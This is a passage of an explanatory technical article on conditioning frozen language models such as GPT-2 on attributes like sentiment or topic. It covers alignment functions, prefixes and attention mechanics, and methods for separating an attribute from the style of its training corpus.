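# Conditioning a frozen language model on learned attribute representations, and what happens to its linguistic quality

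## What does it mean to condition a frozen language model on an attribute?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given an opening such as "The soup was", it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Conditioning the model on an attribute means shifting these probabilities so that the finished text has a chosen property, such as a positive sentiment, a business topic or a given length.

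One way to condition a language model on an attribute is to train a small network on labelled examples. The small network produces a few vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model takes in along with the words of the prompt. Researchers call the language model frozen because its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by its original training, don't change. This approach takes little compute. The model should also write as well as it did before, since its weights are the same, but experiments are needed to check whether it does.

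### From predicting text to predicting text with an attribute

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights until real text gets a high probability under this formula. Controlling an attribute a means conditioning every factor on it too, so the model must compute p(next token | text so far, a) instead of p(next token | text so far). After "The soup was", the token "delicious" might have a probability of 2 per cent without the attribute and 15 per cent when a is "positive".

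GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and most of the early experiments used, has no input for the attribute a, because its training text came without attribute labels. Writing the attribute in front of the prompt had little effect on models of that generation. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Attribute Alignment*, put the word "positive" or "negative" before GPT-2's prompts and had a classifier estimate how likely the output was to carry the intended sentiment. The average was 52 per cent, against 49 per cent with no word added. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that task instructions also failed on GPT-2 and BART and worked only on the much larger GPT-3. Chat models of 2026 routinely follow a request for a positive tone, so the need for learned vectors is much smaller than it was in 2021.

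The output must have the chosen attribute and also be well written. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), treats control and text quality as separate demands, and counts fluency, helpfulness and diversity under quality. Its example of a failure is an on-topic but ungrammatical reply to someone who wants gardening advice: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

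### How extra vectors reach every later word

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Its central operation is attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents a text as a sequence of positions, one per token, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each attention layer, every position has three vectors. The query determines what the position draws from elsewhere in the text, the key determines how much attention other positions give it, and the value is what it passes on to them.

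To compute the output at one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with each available key (the sum of the products of matching entries) and divides it by √d to get a score, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The output is the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the outputs for all positions are softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

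Given "The soup was", the model predicts the next token from the position of "was". Suppose the query at that position is (1, 2). We leave out the division by √d to keep the numbers round. We then add a position at the start that belongs to no word and has its own key and value.

| Position | Key | Score | Value | Weight without the extra position | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 3) | – | 0.40 |
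| The | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| soup | (0, 1) | 2 | (4, 0) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| was | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The output at "was" is (2.9, 0) without the extra position and (1.7, 1.2) with it. If the later layers turn a high second number into a higher probability for words of praise, the text will lean towards praise, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Because the attention weights add up to 1, any attention given to the extra position is taken from the words. In the table, the share of "soup" falls from 0.67 to 0.40. An added vector that draws too much attention can therefore leave too little for the prompt.

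In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Every later position can therefore attend to vectors placed at the start, including the positions of tokens the model has yet to generate. The effect also carries into later layers, because a change to the state at "was" in one layer changes the key and value computed from it in the next.

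A transformer's predictions depend on earlier text only through the stored keys and values, so changing these is enough to steer the text that follows, as *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) points out. Adding new keys and values is also easy, because attention works on sets of any size. *Encoder-Agnostic Adaptation for Conditional Language Generation* (Ziegler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2019) had already used this property to feed outside information into GPT-2 as if it were earlier text.

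### The options around 2020

The option that took the most computation was to train a language model with labels from the start. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) placed a control code, such as Horror or Reviews, at the head of each training sequence, so that the model directly learned the probability of text given its code. Given the opening "A knife", it produces a scream and a spider under Horror and a customer's four-star rating under Reviews. The model had 1.63 billion parameters and trained on 140 GB of text for about two weeks, on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips. Keskar and colleagues also had to choose the codes before training began.

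Full fine-tuning continues training an existing model on labelled text, updating every weight. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, it gave the strongest control over sentiment of all the methods they tried. They object that the model also learns other features of the corpus, so after training on product reviews it tends to write product reviews, which makes it a poor tool for prompts about anything else.

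PPLM, a method from Dathathri and colleagues, steers GPT-2 during generation without changing its weights. It attaches a small classifier that estimates, before each new token, how well the text fits the attribute. PPLM then makes three to ten small changes to the stored keys and values, each calculated to raise that estimate, and samples the token. At a strength setting of zero, the model behaves as it did originally. At higher settings, following the classifier alone soon produces nonsense, so PPLM also penalises distance from the unmodified model's predictions and blends the modified and unmodified probabilities.

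*GeDi* (2020), by Krause and colleagues, changes the large model's output probabilities. A smaller language model, trained with control codes, computes the probability of each candidate token under the desired attribute and under its opposite. GeDi then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text has the desired attribute if that token comes next. If "delicious" has probability 0.04 under "positive" and 0.01 under "negative", and both attributes were equally likely beforehand, the result is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, so GeDi raises the large model's probability for "delicious". This method avoids the repeated updates that make PPLM slow.

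The last option trains a small module in advance and keeps the large model frozen throughout. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, into BERT, a model for classifying text. Li and Liang trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text in every attention layer; a soft prompt is similar but is added only at the input layer. Yu and colleagues trained an alignment function, a small network that maps GPT-2's own encoding of an attribute word to keys and values that GPT-2 can use. "Alignment" here means fitting one set of vectors to another, not aligning AI to human values. Adapters add new steps to the computation inside the network, while prefixes, soft prompts and alignment functions only give the existing attention layers more to attend to.

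### Why keep the model frozen?

The most obvious reason to freeze the model was to save storage. Full fine-tuning produces a modified copy of the whole model for every task or attribute, which was awkward for GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and prohibitive for GPT-3, with 175 billion. Houlsby and colleagues calculated that nine language-understanding tasks required nine times BERT's parameters with full fine-tuning and 1.3 times with adapters, with average scores of 80.4 and 80.0 respectively. Prefixes are even smaller than adapters. Li and Liang's prefix for describing restaurants from a data table had about 250,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model they used. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that soft prompts are less than 0.01 per cent of the model's size for models with over a billion parameters.

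A single frozen model can also serve many purposes at once. Li and Liang imagined a service with a separate prefix for each user, trained only on that user's data. The operator could process requests from different users in one batch and remove a user by deleting their prefix. Training a new module cannot damage an old one, because the only weights they share are frozen.

The third motive, keeping the original model's language, had less evidence behind it. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that a pretrained model's ability to write depends on the particular values of its weights, and that training harms the writing if it moves the weights far from those values. They compared two ways of feeding a sentiment label into GPT-2 and training it to write film reviews. The method that changed the weights less also predicted held-out reviews better and matched the wanted sentiment more often (92.3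 per cent against 88.8). This result supports their suspicion but doesn't establish it, because the two methods also differed in architecture and both left all the weights free to change. Freezing goes further and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Li and Liang wrote only that preserving the weights "might help" on unfamiliar domains, and when they did find a gain there, they called its cause an open question. Yu and colleagues made a stronger claim. Since their method trains none of the language model's weights, they concluded that it controls the text "without sacrificing the linguistic quality" of the original.

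### Fixed parameters and preserved outputs

A model's outputs depend on its weights and everything they operate on, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that output quality is preserved. In the soup example, the weights stayed fixed, but the output changed from (2.9, 0) to (1.7, 1.2).

Because the language model's weights are frozen, removing the added vectors restores the base model exactly, with the same probability for every token as before. Full fine-tuning allows this only if someone has kept a copy of the old weights. However, freezing does not guarantee that the model behaves the same with the vectors in place, which is how it generates the text users read.

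Theory does not set a reassuring limit on how much conditioning can change a frozen model's output. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), suitable prefixes can make a frozen transformer approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, although the proof does not guarantee that training would find them. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends this result to untrained transformers with random weights. For any function in a certain smooth class, some soft prompt almost surely makes the model approximate it. Since soft prompts can have this much effect on a random network, poorly chosen ones can presumably make a good model write badly.

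Early experiments already showed drift. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards a sentiment, human raters' fluency scores fell from 3.54 out of 5 for the base model to 2.79. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, hardly changed (42.1 before steering, 41.8 after), so it would not have revealed the decline on its own. Generating several candidates and keeping the best raised the fluency score to 3.29. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the simplest alignment function left GPT-2's weights untouched, yet a classifier gave the output an average probability of 59 per cent of coming from the film-review corpus, compared with 18 per cent for the base model and 92 per cent after full fine-tuning.

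Those three figures show why the claim needs splitting into two comparisons. A frozen model with added vectors may write better than a fully fine-tuned model and still write worse than the base model, so each comparison needs its own evidence. A change in weights is not proof of harm either, since light fine-tuning on varied text might do very little damage. Tests should measure whether a frozen model conditioned on learned vectors keeps more of its fluency, diversity and ability to continue unfamiliar prompts than the same model fully fine-tuned on the same labelled data, and how far it falls short of the base model in each.

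The issue persists in newer models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that alter the internal activations of two frozen Gemma 2 models. No method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-made prompt without also causing greater side effects. When the prompts were in languages other than English, the output often still expressed the concept, but its fluency and relevance to the request tended to fall further than with English prompts.

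## How does an alignment function make an attribute visible to the model's attention?

GPT-2 does not treat a single word at the front of a text as an instruction about the rest, so Yu and colleagues first convert the word's encoding with an alignment function. Some earlier systems did respond to such a word, but only because their developers had trained the whole model with it in place.

### Language codes

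The idea came from machine translation. In 2016 Google supported more than 100 languages, so covering every ordered pair separately would in theory have required about 10,000 models. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, showed that a single model could handle several pairs if each source sentence began with an artificial token for the target language. To translate "Hello, how are you?" into Spanish, the system puts a Spanish token before the English words. The rest of the architecture stays the same. The source language needs no token because the model can usually infer it from the sentence.

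The token has no learned meaning at first, but acquires one during training because it always accompanies Spanish translations and every weight can adjust to that. Training took up to three weeks on roughly 100 graphics processors, depending on the number of languages. One model that translated from English into both German and French, with equal amounts of training data for each, scored 0.30 BLEU points higher on German and 2.11 lower on French than separate models. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. A model that often translated into the wrong language would have scored far worse, so the token evidently controlled the output language.

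It even worked for language pairs that were missing from the training data. A model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish. Johnson and colleagues also mention earlier translation systems in which a token set the level of politeness or determined whether sentences were active or passive, which is very close to controlling an attribute.

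A frozen model can't learn a new token this way, because its weights can't change. The simplest alternative is to put a word GPT-2 already knows before the prompt, so that the text begins "positive Once upon a time". Yu and colleagues expected this to disturb the model. GPT-2's training text didn't consist of labels followed by ordinary sentences, so what it had learned about how sentences continue from their opening words might no longer apply. Their test results are consistent with this, as the average perplexity of the output rose from 37.8 to 57.5 with the added word. However, they calculated perplexity over the prompt as well as the continuation, and they don't say whether they counted the attribute word, which could raise the score by itself.

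### Pseudo self-attention

The extra keys and values don't have to come from words at all. Ziegler and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to write from any kind of input, including images, and called their method pseudo self-attention. A separate network, the encoder, turns the input into a set of vectors X. With Y for the vectors of the text so far, each attention layer then computes

softmax( (Y W_q) [X U_k ; Y W_k]ᵀ ) [X U_v ; Y W_v]

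The semicolons mean that the rows of the first matrix go on top of the rows of the second. W_q, W_k and W_v are GPT-2's own matrices, which produce queries, keys and values from the text. U_k and U_v are new. They turn the encoder's vectors into keys and values that fit the same attention layer, so the text's queries can score both sets of keys together. Ziegler and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a pair of new matrices in every layer adds about 14 million weights in total.

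The main alternative at the time, context attention, inserts a new attention layer with random starting weights at each level of the model. It did somewhat worse than pseudo self-attention on the sentiment task, and far worse when Ziegler and colleagues trained both to write stories from one-sentence prompts, with 300,000 examples. They checked whether the model gave each test story a higher probability under its true prompt than under any of nine others. It did so 81.8 per cent of the time with pseudo self-attention but 9.3 per cent with context attention, which is about as good as guessing. The context attention model had failed to learn the task, and its perplexity was above 5,000.

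In *Unsupervised Pre-training for Natural Language Generation*, a review of early methods, Liu and Lin (2019) suggest also judging such designs by how much the pretrained weights have to change to take in the new information. In Yu and colleagues' method, these weights don't change. Like pseudo self-attention, the method feeds GPT-2 artificial "earlier text", but it trains only the part that produces this text, whereas pseudo self-attention trains GPT-2 as well.

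### Following "positive" through GPT-2

Yu and colleagues use GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They first run the attribute word through the model by itself. GPT-2 looks up the embedding of "positive" and adds a vector that marks position 0. From the sum, the first layer computes a query, a key and a value, each the same length as the embedding. Because "positive" is the only word, it attends only to itself. The result goes to the second layer, which computes a new key and value, and so on up to the last layer.

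The method keeps the 24 keys and 24 values, which the paper calls K_a and V_a, and discards everything else, including GPT-2's prediction of the word after "positive". That leaves 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. A two-token attribute gives twice as many.

Since no position in GPT-2 can attend to later ones, "positive" has the same keys and values alone as it would have at the head of a text. Up to this point, then, the method has gained nothing over writing the word before the prompt. The difference comes from a small network F, which transforms the keys and values before they go in front of the text's own keys K and values V:

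K′ = [F(K_a) ; K]

V′ = [F(V_a) ; V]

F consists of two linear layers with a ReLU between them, so F(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and b₁ and b₂ are vectors. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Attention then works as usual, with K′ and V′ in place of K and V.

In "The soup was" again, the query at "was" is (1, 2) and the three words have scores of 0, 2 and 1. Suppose GPT-2's own key for "positive" is (1, −1) and its value is (1, 3). The score for "positive" is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so it receives only 3 per cent of the attention. The output at "was" is (2.8, 0.1), almost the same as the (2.9, 0) it would be without "positive".

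We now add an F in which W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), W₂ changes nothing and the b's are zero. W₁ turns the key into (2, −1), and the ReLU turns that into (2, 0). The same steps turn the value into (−2, 3) and then (0, 3). The score rises to 2, the share of attention rises to 40 per cent, and the output changes to (1.7, 1.2). The information about "positive" was already there, but its key did not match the query at "was". F can make later words attend to the attribute by changing its key, and can change what they receive by changing its value.

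GPT-2's code needs no changes to use the output of F. The library that Yu and colleagues built on already accepts stored keys and values, which saves the model from recomputing them for every new token. Each layer puts these before the keys and values of the current text, as Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows, so the output of F can be passed in the same way.

F's output doesn't have to resemble any real word. Normally a word's key in layer 10 depends on how layers 1 to 9 processed that word. F rewrites the keys and values after the run is over, so it can change them in layer 9 without affecting the attribute's key in layer 10, which no choice of written word would allow.

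### Why the text still starts at position 0

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. When the stored keys and values already include those of one token, Hugging Face's code by default gives the first token of the prompt position 1. Yu and colleagues override this and start the text at position 0, as if nothing came before it.

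This way, every token of the prompt enters the frozen model with the same vector it would have without the attribute. In the first layer, the text's queries, keys and values are therefore identical to the base model's, and all differences in the output begin with the text's attention to the added vectors. The attribute's length doesn't affect the prompt's positions either. With default numbering, "educational institution", one of the topics in the experiments, would shift the prompt to later positions than "film" would.

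"Positive" and the first word of the prompt now both have position 0, but this causes no conflict because the attention layer never compares position numbers. A position number affects a key only through the vector from which the model computes that key.

### Training the function

The training data is labeled text. For sentiment, Yu and colleagues used sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with "positive" or "negative" as the attribute word. For topics, they used AG News, which contains news articles on four topics, and DBpedia, which contains definitions from Wikipedia in 14 categories.

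The label goes through GPT-2 and F, and GPT-2 then predicts the sentence one token at a time while attending to the result. The loss is the usual one for language models, with the attribute a as an extra condition:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | a, x₍:ₜ₎)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and x₍:ₜ₎ is the sequence of tokens before it. Suppose the sentence is "The director is great", its label is "positive", and GPT-2 gives "great" a probability of 0.02 after the first three words. This token contributes −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. If a change in F raises the probability to 0.04, the contribution falls to about 3.2. Training calculates how each weight of F affects the loss and shifts that weight in the direction that lowers it. The calculation passes back through GPT-2's layers to reach F but does not change their weights.

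This training also discourages F from producing vectors that disturb GPT-2, even though such vectors are as unfamiliar to GPT-2 as sentences with "positive" added to the front. Vectors that made real sentences improbable would raise the loss, and the next updates would move F away from them, whereas a written word is never adjusted in this way. The perplexity of the output is consistent with this. It is 40.2 with the basic alignment function, much closer to the base model's 37.8 than to the 57.5 with the written word. However, the correction covers only text like the training data, so the effect on other prompts remains an open question.

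The loss doesn't refer to sentiment directly. F learns about sentiment only because the label helps with prediction, as "great" is more common in positive reviews and "dull" in negative ones. F will also learn anything else that helps. All the sentences come from film reviews, so vectors that make GPT-2 assign a higher probability to film-review language lower the loss under both labels.

Yu and colleagues blame this for the weak results of the basic version. A classifier gave its output an average probability of 52.6 per cent of having the intended sentiment, hardly more than when they wrote the word before the prompt. Versions that separate the attribute from the style of the corpus reached 64 to 69 per cent. In the basic version, most of what F made visible to GPT-2's attention was something other than the difference between positive and negative.

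To generate text, the operator supplies an attribute word and a prompt. Yu and colleagues sampled each new token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent (nucleus sampling), with a maximum length of 40. Given the attribute "business" and the prompt "The issue focused on", one of the later versions produced text about regulations that prevent banks from moving money abroad. A classifier had picked this text as the most on-topic, so it shows the method at its best.

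### Why start from a word?

One could leave out the attribute word and train the 49,152 numbers directly, which is essentially what a prefix does. *Attribute Representation in Neural Language Models* (Yu, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that also describes the method, discusses both approaches. For languages, Yu chose to learn the vectors directly, by training a network to restore the order of shuffled words in sentences. The network learned a vector of 50 numbers for each of 29 languages, and a thirtieth language would have needed its own training.

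For sentiments and topics, Yu and colleagues transformed encodings that GPT-2 already had before F was trained, such as those for "business" and "sports". A single F can learn to convert them all. An operator can even enter a word that F never saw in training, although Yu and colleagues published only a few examples of this. The method requires a word or short phrase for the attribute, which is easy to find for "athlete" but harder for the style of a particular author.

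### What the description leaves open

Yu and colleagues use the same symbol, F, for keys and values and give it no layer number. Read literally, this means that one small network transforms all 48 vectors, but they don't state this outright, and separate networks for each layer, or for keys and values, would also fit their description. Sharing one network is at least feasible, because K_a and V_a already differ from layer to layer and the network's outputs can therefore differ too. In pseudo self-attention, by contrast, every layer receives the same X, and only U_k and U_v can adapt it to the layer.

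Alternatively, F might operate on 64 numbers at a time instead of 1,024. GPT-2 medium divides each key and value among 16 attention heads, which work in parallel on 64 numbers each, and Hugging Face's code stores keys and values in this divided form. The table gives the size of F under each reading, assuming its middle layer is as wide as its input.

| Arrangement of F | Networks | Trainable weights | Compared with GPT-2 medium |
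|---|---|---|---|
| 64 numbers at a time, shared throughout | 1 | 8,320 | 0.002% |
| Whole vectors, shared throughout | 1 | 2.1 million | 0.6% |
| Whole vectors, one network for keys and one for values | 2 | 4.2 million | 1.2% |
| Whole vectors, separate networks for keys and values in every layer | 48 | 101 million | 28% |

The alignment function is very unlikely to be a network that takes in all 49,152 numbers at once, because a single square matrix of that width would have 2.4 billion entries, almost seven times the number of parameters in GPT-2 medium.

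The size of F matters for any comparison with other methods. With 8,320 weights, F could memorise little of its training corpus, whereas 101 million weights would make it nearly as large as the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million.

### Training time, generation time and storage

With the basic alignment function, one pass through the film-review sentences took Yu and colleagues about 250 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The versions that separate the attribute from corpus style took about 720 seconds each.

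Training F should take somewhat less time than full fine-tuning because it skips calculating updates for GPT-2's weights, which by a common rule of thumb is about a third of the work in each training step. GPT-2 still has to process every sentence, and the error signal still has to travel back through all 24 layers, since F supplies vectors to the first layer as well as the last.

Generation should be almost as fast as with the base model, because F has to run only once for each attribute and each new token then attends to just one or two extra positions. This avoids PPLM's repeated updates. Yu and colleagues report about 3.5 seconds to generate and evaluate 30 texts for a prompt.

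The clearer advantage is storage. At four bytes per number, a fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 medium takes 1.4 gigabytes. An F with 2.1 million weights takes about 8 megabytes, and the largest arrangement in the table takes about 400 megabytes. Yu and colleagues stress that one function serves all attributes, whereas adapters need a new set of weights for each task. This isn't an advantage over full fine-tuning, because their fine-tuned model also handled both sentiments in a single copy, with the label written before each sentence. The alignment function saves storage over full fine-tuning because it shares GPT-2 itself, so a second corpus requires another F rather than another 1.4-gigabyte model.

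An operator who needs only a fixed list of attributes could save even more by computing F's output for each attribute once, storing it and deleting F. The output for "positive", for example, is always the same 49,152 numbers, or about 200 kilobytes. Without F, the operator could not enter new attribute words later.

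## How can an attribute be separated from the style of its training data?

When an alignment function trains on film reviews, learning film-review language can lower the loss more than learning sentiment does. Suppose "It was a" continues with "film" in 30 per cent of all reviews and with "brilliant" in 20 per cent of very positive ones, and GPT-2 by itself gives each word a probability of 1 per cent. Raising the probability of "film" to 30 per cent lowers the loss by log(0.30 / 0.01), or 3.4, whenever the word occurs, an average of about 1.0 per sentence. Raising the probability of "brilliant" to 20 per cent lowers the loss by an average of about 0.6 per sentence, and only in very positive reviews.

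Prefixes have the same problem. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, trained prefixes for a frozen GPT-2 medium on film reviews from IMDb. Their topic classifier labelled up to 98 per cent of the reviews as science and technology, presumably because it had no category for film, so that label is a rough sign of film-review text. Text generated with the prefixes scored 91 out of 100 on this unwanted topic and only 72 on the intended sentiment.

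### A second representation for the corpus

Yu and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, AC, adds a representation d of the corpus next to the attribute a. GPT-2 encodes a special marker for "movie review", a separate alignment function F_d transforms the result, and both sets of vectors go in front of the text:

K″ = [F(K_a) ; F_d(K_d) ; K]

V″ = [F(V_a) ; F_d(V_d) ; V]

During training, every sentence attends to both a and d. At generation, the operator keeps a and leaves out d. The hope is that F_d will have learned what all the reviews have in common, and F only what distinguishes the labels.

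The loss does not enforce this division, because it depends only on the combined effect of the two sets of vectors. F also runs on every training sentence, so it can learn the vocabulary of film reviews as easily as F_d can. The results are consistent with this. AC controlled sentiment much better than the basic version, but its output resembled film reviews just as strongly.

Researchers have since had more success adding something during training and removing it afterwards, although they trained the model's own weights rather than keeping them frozen. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and dropped it for the test, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. The instruction already made the model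 write Spanish, so producing Spanish required little change to the weights. In a test with insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect.

The marker in AC meant nothing to GPT-2 at the start, so it couldn't account for the film-review style until F_d had learned it, and F was learning at the same time. A remedy might be to train the unwanted part first. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inoculation Adapters* with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. They trained one LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, trained a second on data with both traits, and then discarded the first. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, written in a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not produce on request. With the first LoRA in place, the model learned to write French without reliably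 learning the cipher, but it learned both when an instruction to use the cipher replaced that LoRA.

Riché and colleagues compared these adapters with four other methods. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered better trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though the margins were uncertain. The equivalent for AC would be to train F_d on unlabelled reviews, freeze it, and then train F. Yu and colleagues trained F_d and F together.

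### A penalty for leaving the base model

The second remedy, ACK, keeps the corpus representation and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the conditioned model and q for the base model, the usual form is

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The formula makes no distinction between sentiment and style. It penalises a higher probability for "brilliant" in the same way as one for "film", and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep the alignment function from learning useful changes.

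They tried multiplying the penalty by 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose 0.01. At that setting, the penalty can hardly restrain the model. If the conditioned model came to match the reviews perfectly, its average loss per token would fall by exactly D, and the penalty would add back 1 per cent of D. For "film" in the example above, the loss would fall by 1.0 and the penalty would add back 0.01.

A stronger penalty might not work better. Riché and colleagues tested a similar one, which held the fine-tuned model close to the original on neutral text. It did worst overall of the four established methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three strengths for each experiment.

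### Subtracting the corpus

The third remedy, ACB, changes both training and generation. To choose a token, GPT-2 runs once with a and d in front of the text and once with d alone. ACB then gives each candidate token x the score

log p(x | a, d) − λ log p(x | d)

and samples in proportion to e raised to that score, which is p(x | a, d) / p(x | d)^λ. The number λ sets how much of the corpus to subtract, and Yu and colleagues used 0.1.

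In the table, a is "very positive", the label on a fifth of the reviews, and the text so far is "It was a".

| Next word | Probability with a and d | Probability with d alone | Weight at λ = 0.1 | Weight at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 4 |
| film | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1 |
| morning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 |

With no subtraction, "film" is the most likely of the three words and six times as likely as "morning". At λ = 0.1, it is still the most likely and five times as likely as "morning". At λ = 1, "film" and "morning" are equally likely, and "brilliant" is four times as likely as either.

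ACB's vectors reach GPT-2 through its attention layers, but the final probabilities come from combining two output distributions, as in GeDi. The second run adds only about 0.1 seconds for every 30 texts.

### What the sampling rule removes

Bayes' rule makes it possible to see what is left after the subtraction. The following analysis rests on the equations and is not a claim that Yu and colleagues make. For any text or token x,

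p(x | a, d) = p(a | x, d) × p(x | d) / p(a | d)

Taking logarithms and substituting this into the score gives

log p(a | x, d) + (1 − λ) log p(x | d) − log p(a | d)

The last term is the same for every x, so it does not affect the choice. The first term is the evidence that x carries the attribute. In the example, the probability that a review is very positive is 0.8 if the next word is "brilliant" and 0.2 if it is "film" or "morning". The middle term reflects the corpus, and nine tenths of it remains at λ = 0.1.

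A larger λ would remove more of the style, but log p(x | d) also reflects which words can follow which. At λ = 1 only the evidence for the attribute is left, and a word that makes no sense in the sentence can score as well as one that fits. The rule comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, in which Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it to stop chatbots from replying "I don't know" to everything and gave an equivalent form of it. They found that the subtraction penalised fluent replies along with dull ones and led to ungrammatical output, so they applied it only to the first few words of each reply. Yu and colleagues also tried λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and preferred 0.1 on a separate set of prompts.

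The derivation has a deeper problem. Yu and colleagues were after p(x | a), the probability of a text given the attribute and no particular corpus. They start from a correct identity in which, apart from constants, p(x | a) is the product of two ratios. The first ratio is p(x | a, d) / p(x | d), and the second ratio is p(x, a) / p(a | x, d).

They keep the first ratio and drop the second, partly because they assume that p(a | x, d) is roughly constant for a given sentence. By Bayes' rule, however, the first ratio is that same p(a | x, d) divided by a constant. It cancels with the denominator of the second ratio, leaving p(x, a), which is in the part they dropped. That part contains p(x), the base model's estimate of how plausible the text is.

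Restoring it suggests a different rule. Since p(x, a) = p(x) × p(a | x), one can take p(x) from the base model and use the reviews only to estimate how strongly x indicates the attribute:

log p(x) + log p(x | a, d) − log p(x | d)

This rule subtracts the whole corpus term without losing grammar, because the base model supplies the grammar. If the base model gives "brilliant", "film" and "morning" probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the weights become 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03, and "film" drops to last place. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) sets out the same principle for a single token, which is to multiply the language model's probability by the factor by which that token raises the probability of the attribute. GeDi works in much the same way. Yu and colleagues do not report testing this three-part rule with alignment functions.

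### What the loss does

The sampling rule at λ = 0.1 changes so little that it probably can't explain why ACB's output resembled film reviews much less than AC's did. The training loss is a more likely cause:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | a, d, x₍:ₜ₎) + Σₜ log p(xₜ | d, x₍:ₜ₎)

The first sum is the usual loss with both representations present. The second sum has the opposite sign, so training lowers the probability of real film-review sentences when GPT-2 attends to d alone. The formula does not limit this decrease, since log p falls without bound as p approaches zero.

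This doesn't fit the derivation, in which p(x | d) stands for the distribution of film-review text, because this loss moves p(x | d) away from that distribution. Subtracting log p(x | d) might even make film-review words slightly more likely.

The loss could still reduce the style in two other ways. ACB keeps d during generation, whereas AC removes it. In ACB, vectors trained to make film reviews improbable therefore still precede the prompt, and they may reduce the style while a supplies the sentiment. Alternatively, the conditioned model may have learned less from the reviews and stayed closer to GPT-2, since training can lower the loss by lowering p(x | d) instead of raising p(x | a, d).

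The reported runs can't separate the effects of the three differences between AC and ACB, which are the loss, the presence of d at generation and the subtraction. Sampling from the ACB-trained vectors at λ = 0 would isolate the effect of the subtraction, and applying the subtraction rule to AC-trained vectors would show its effect without ACB's unusual loss. Yu and colleagues report neither test, and they give no scores for λ = 0.5 or λ = 1.

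Earlier work on dialogue suggests that the loss and the rule are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues trained their models with the ordinary loss and subtracted only when generating replies. Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018), in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, note that replies don't become more diverse when the subtraction is part of training. Subtracting during generation raised the share of distinct words in their English film-subtitle dialogues from 1.4 to 6.5 per cent.

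ACB controlled sentiment slightly less well than AC. Yu and colleagues suspect that the two representations "still mingle with each other", so that removing the corpus representation also removes some of the sentiment. This is plausible for film reviews, where praise and blame are a large part of the style. The two versions controlled topic about equally well, and Yu and colleagues infer that topic is less closely tied to style than sentiment is.

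### Focused Prefix Tuning

Ma and colleagues subtract the corpus in a way that is easier to interpret. They train a specific prefix on the reviews with one label and a general prefix on all the reviews, each with the ordinary loss and with GPT-2 frozen. The general prefix therefore does learn the distribution of film-review text. At each step GPT-2 runs once with each prefix, and the score of a token is

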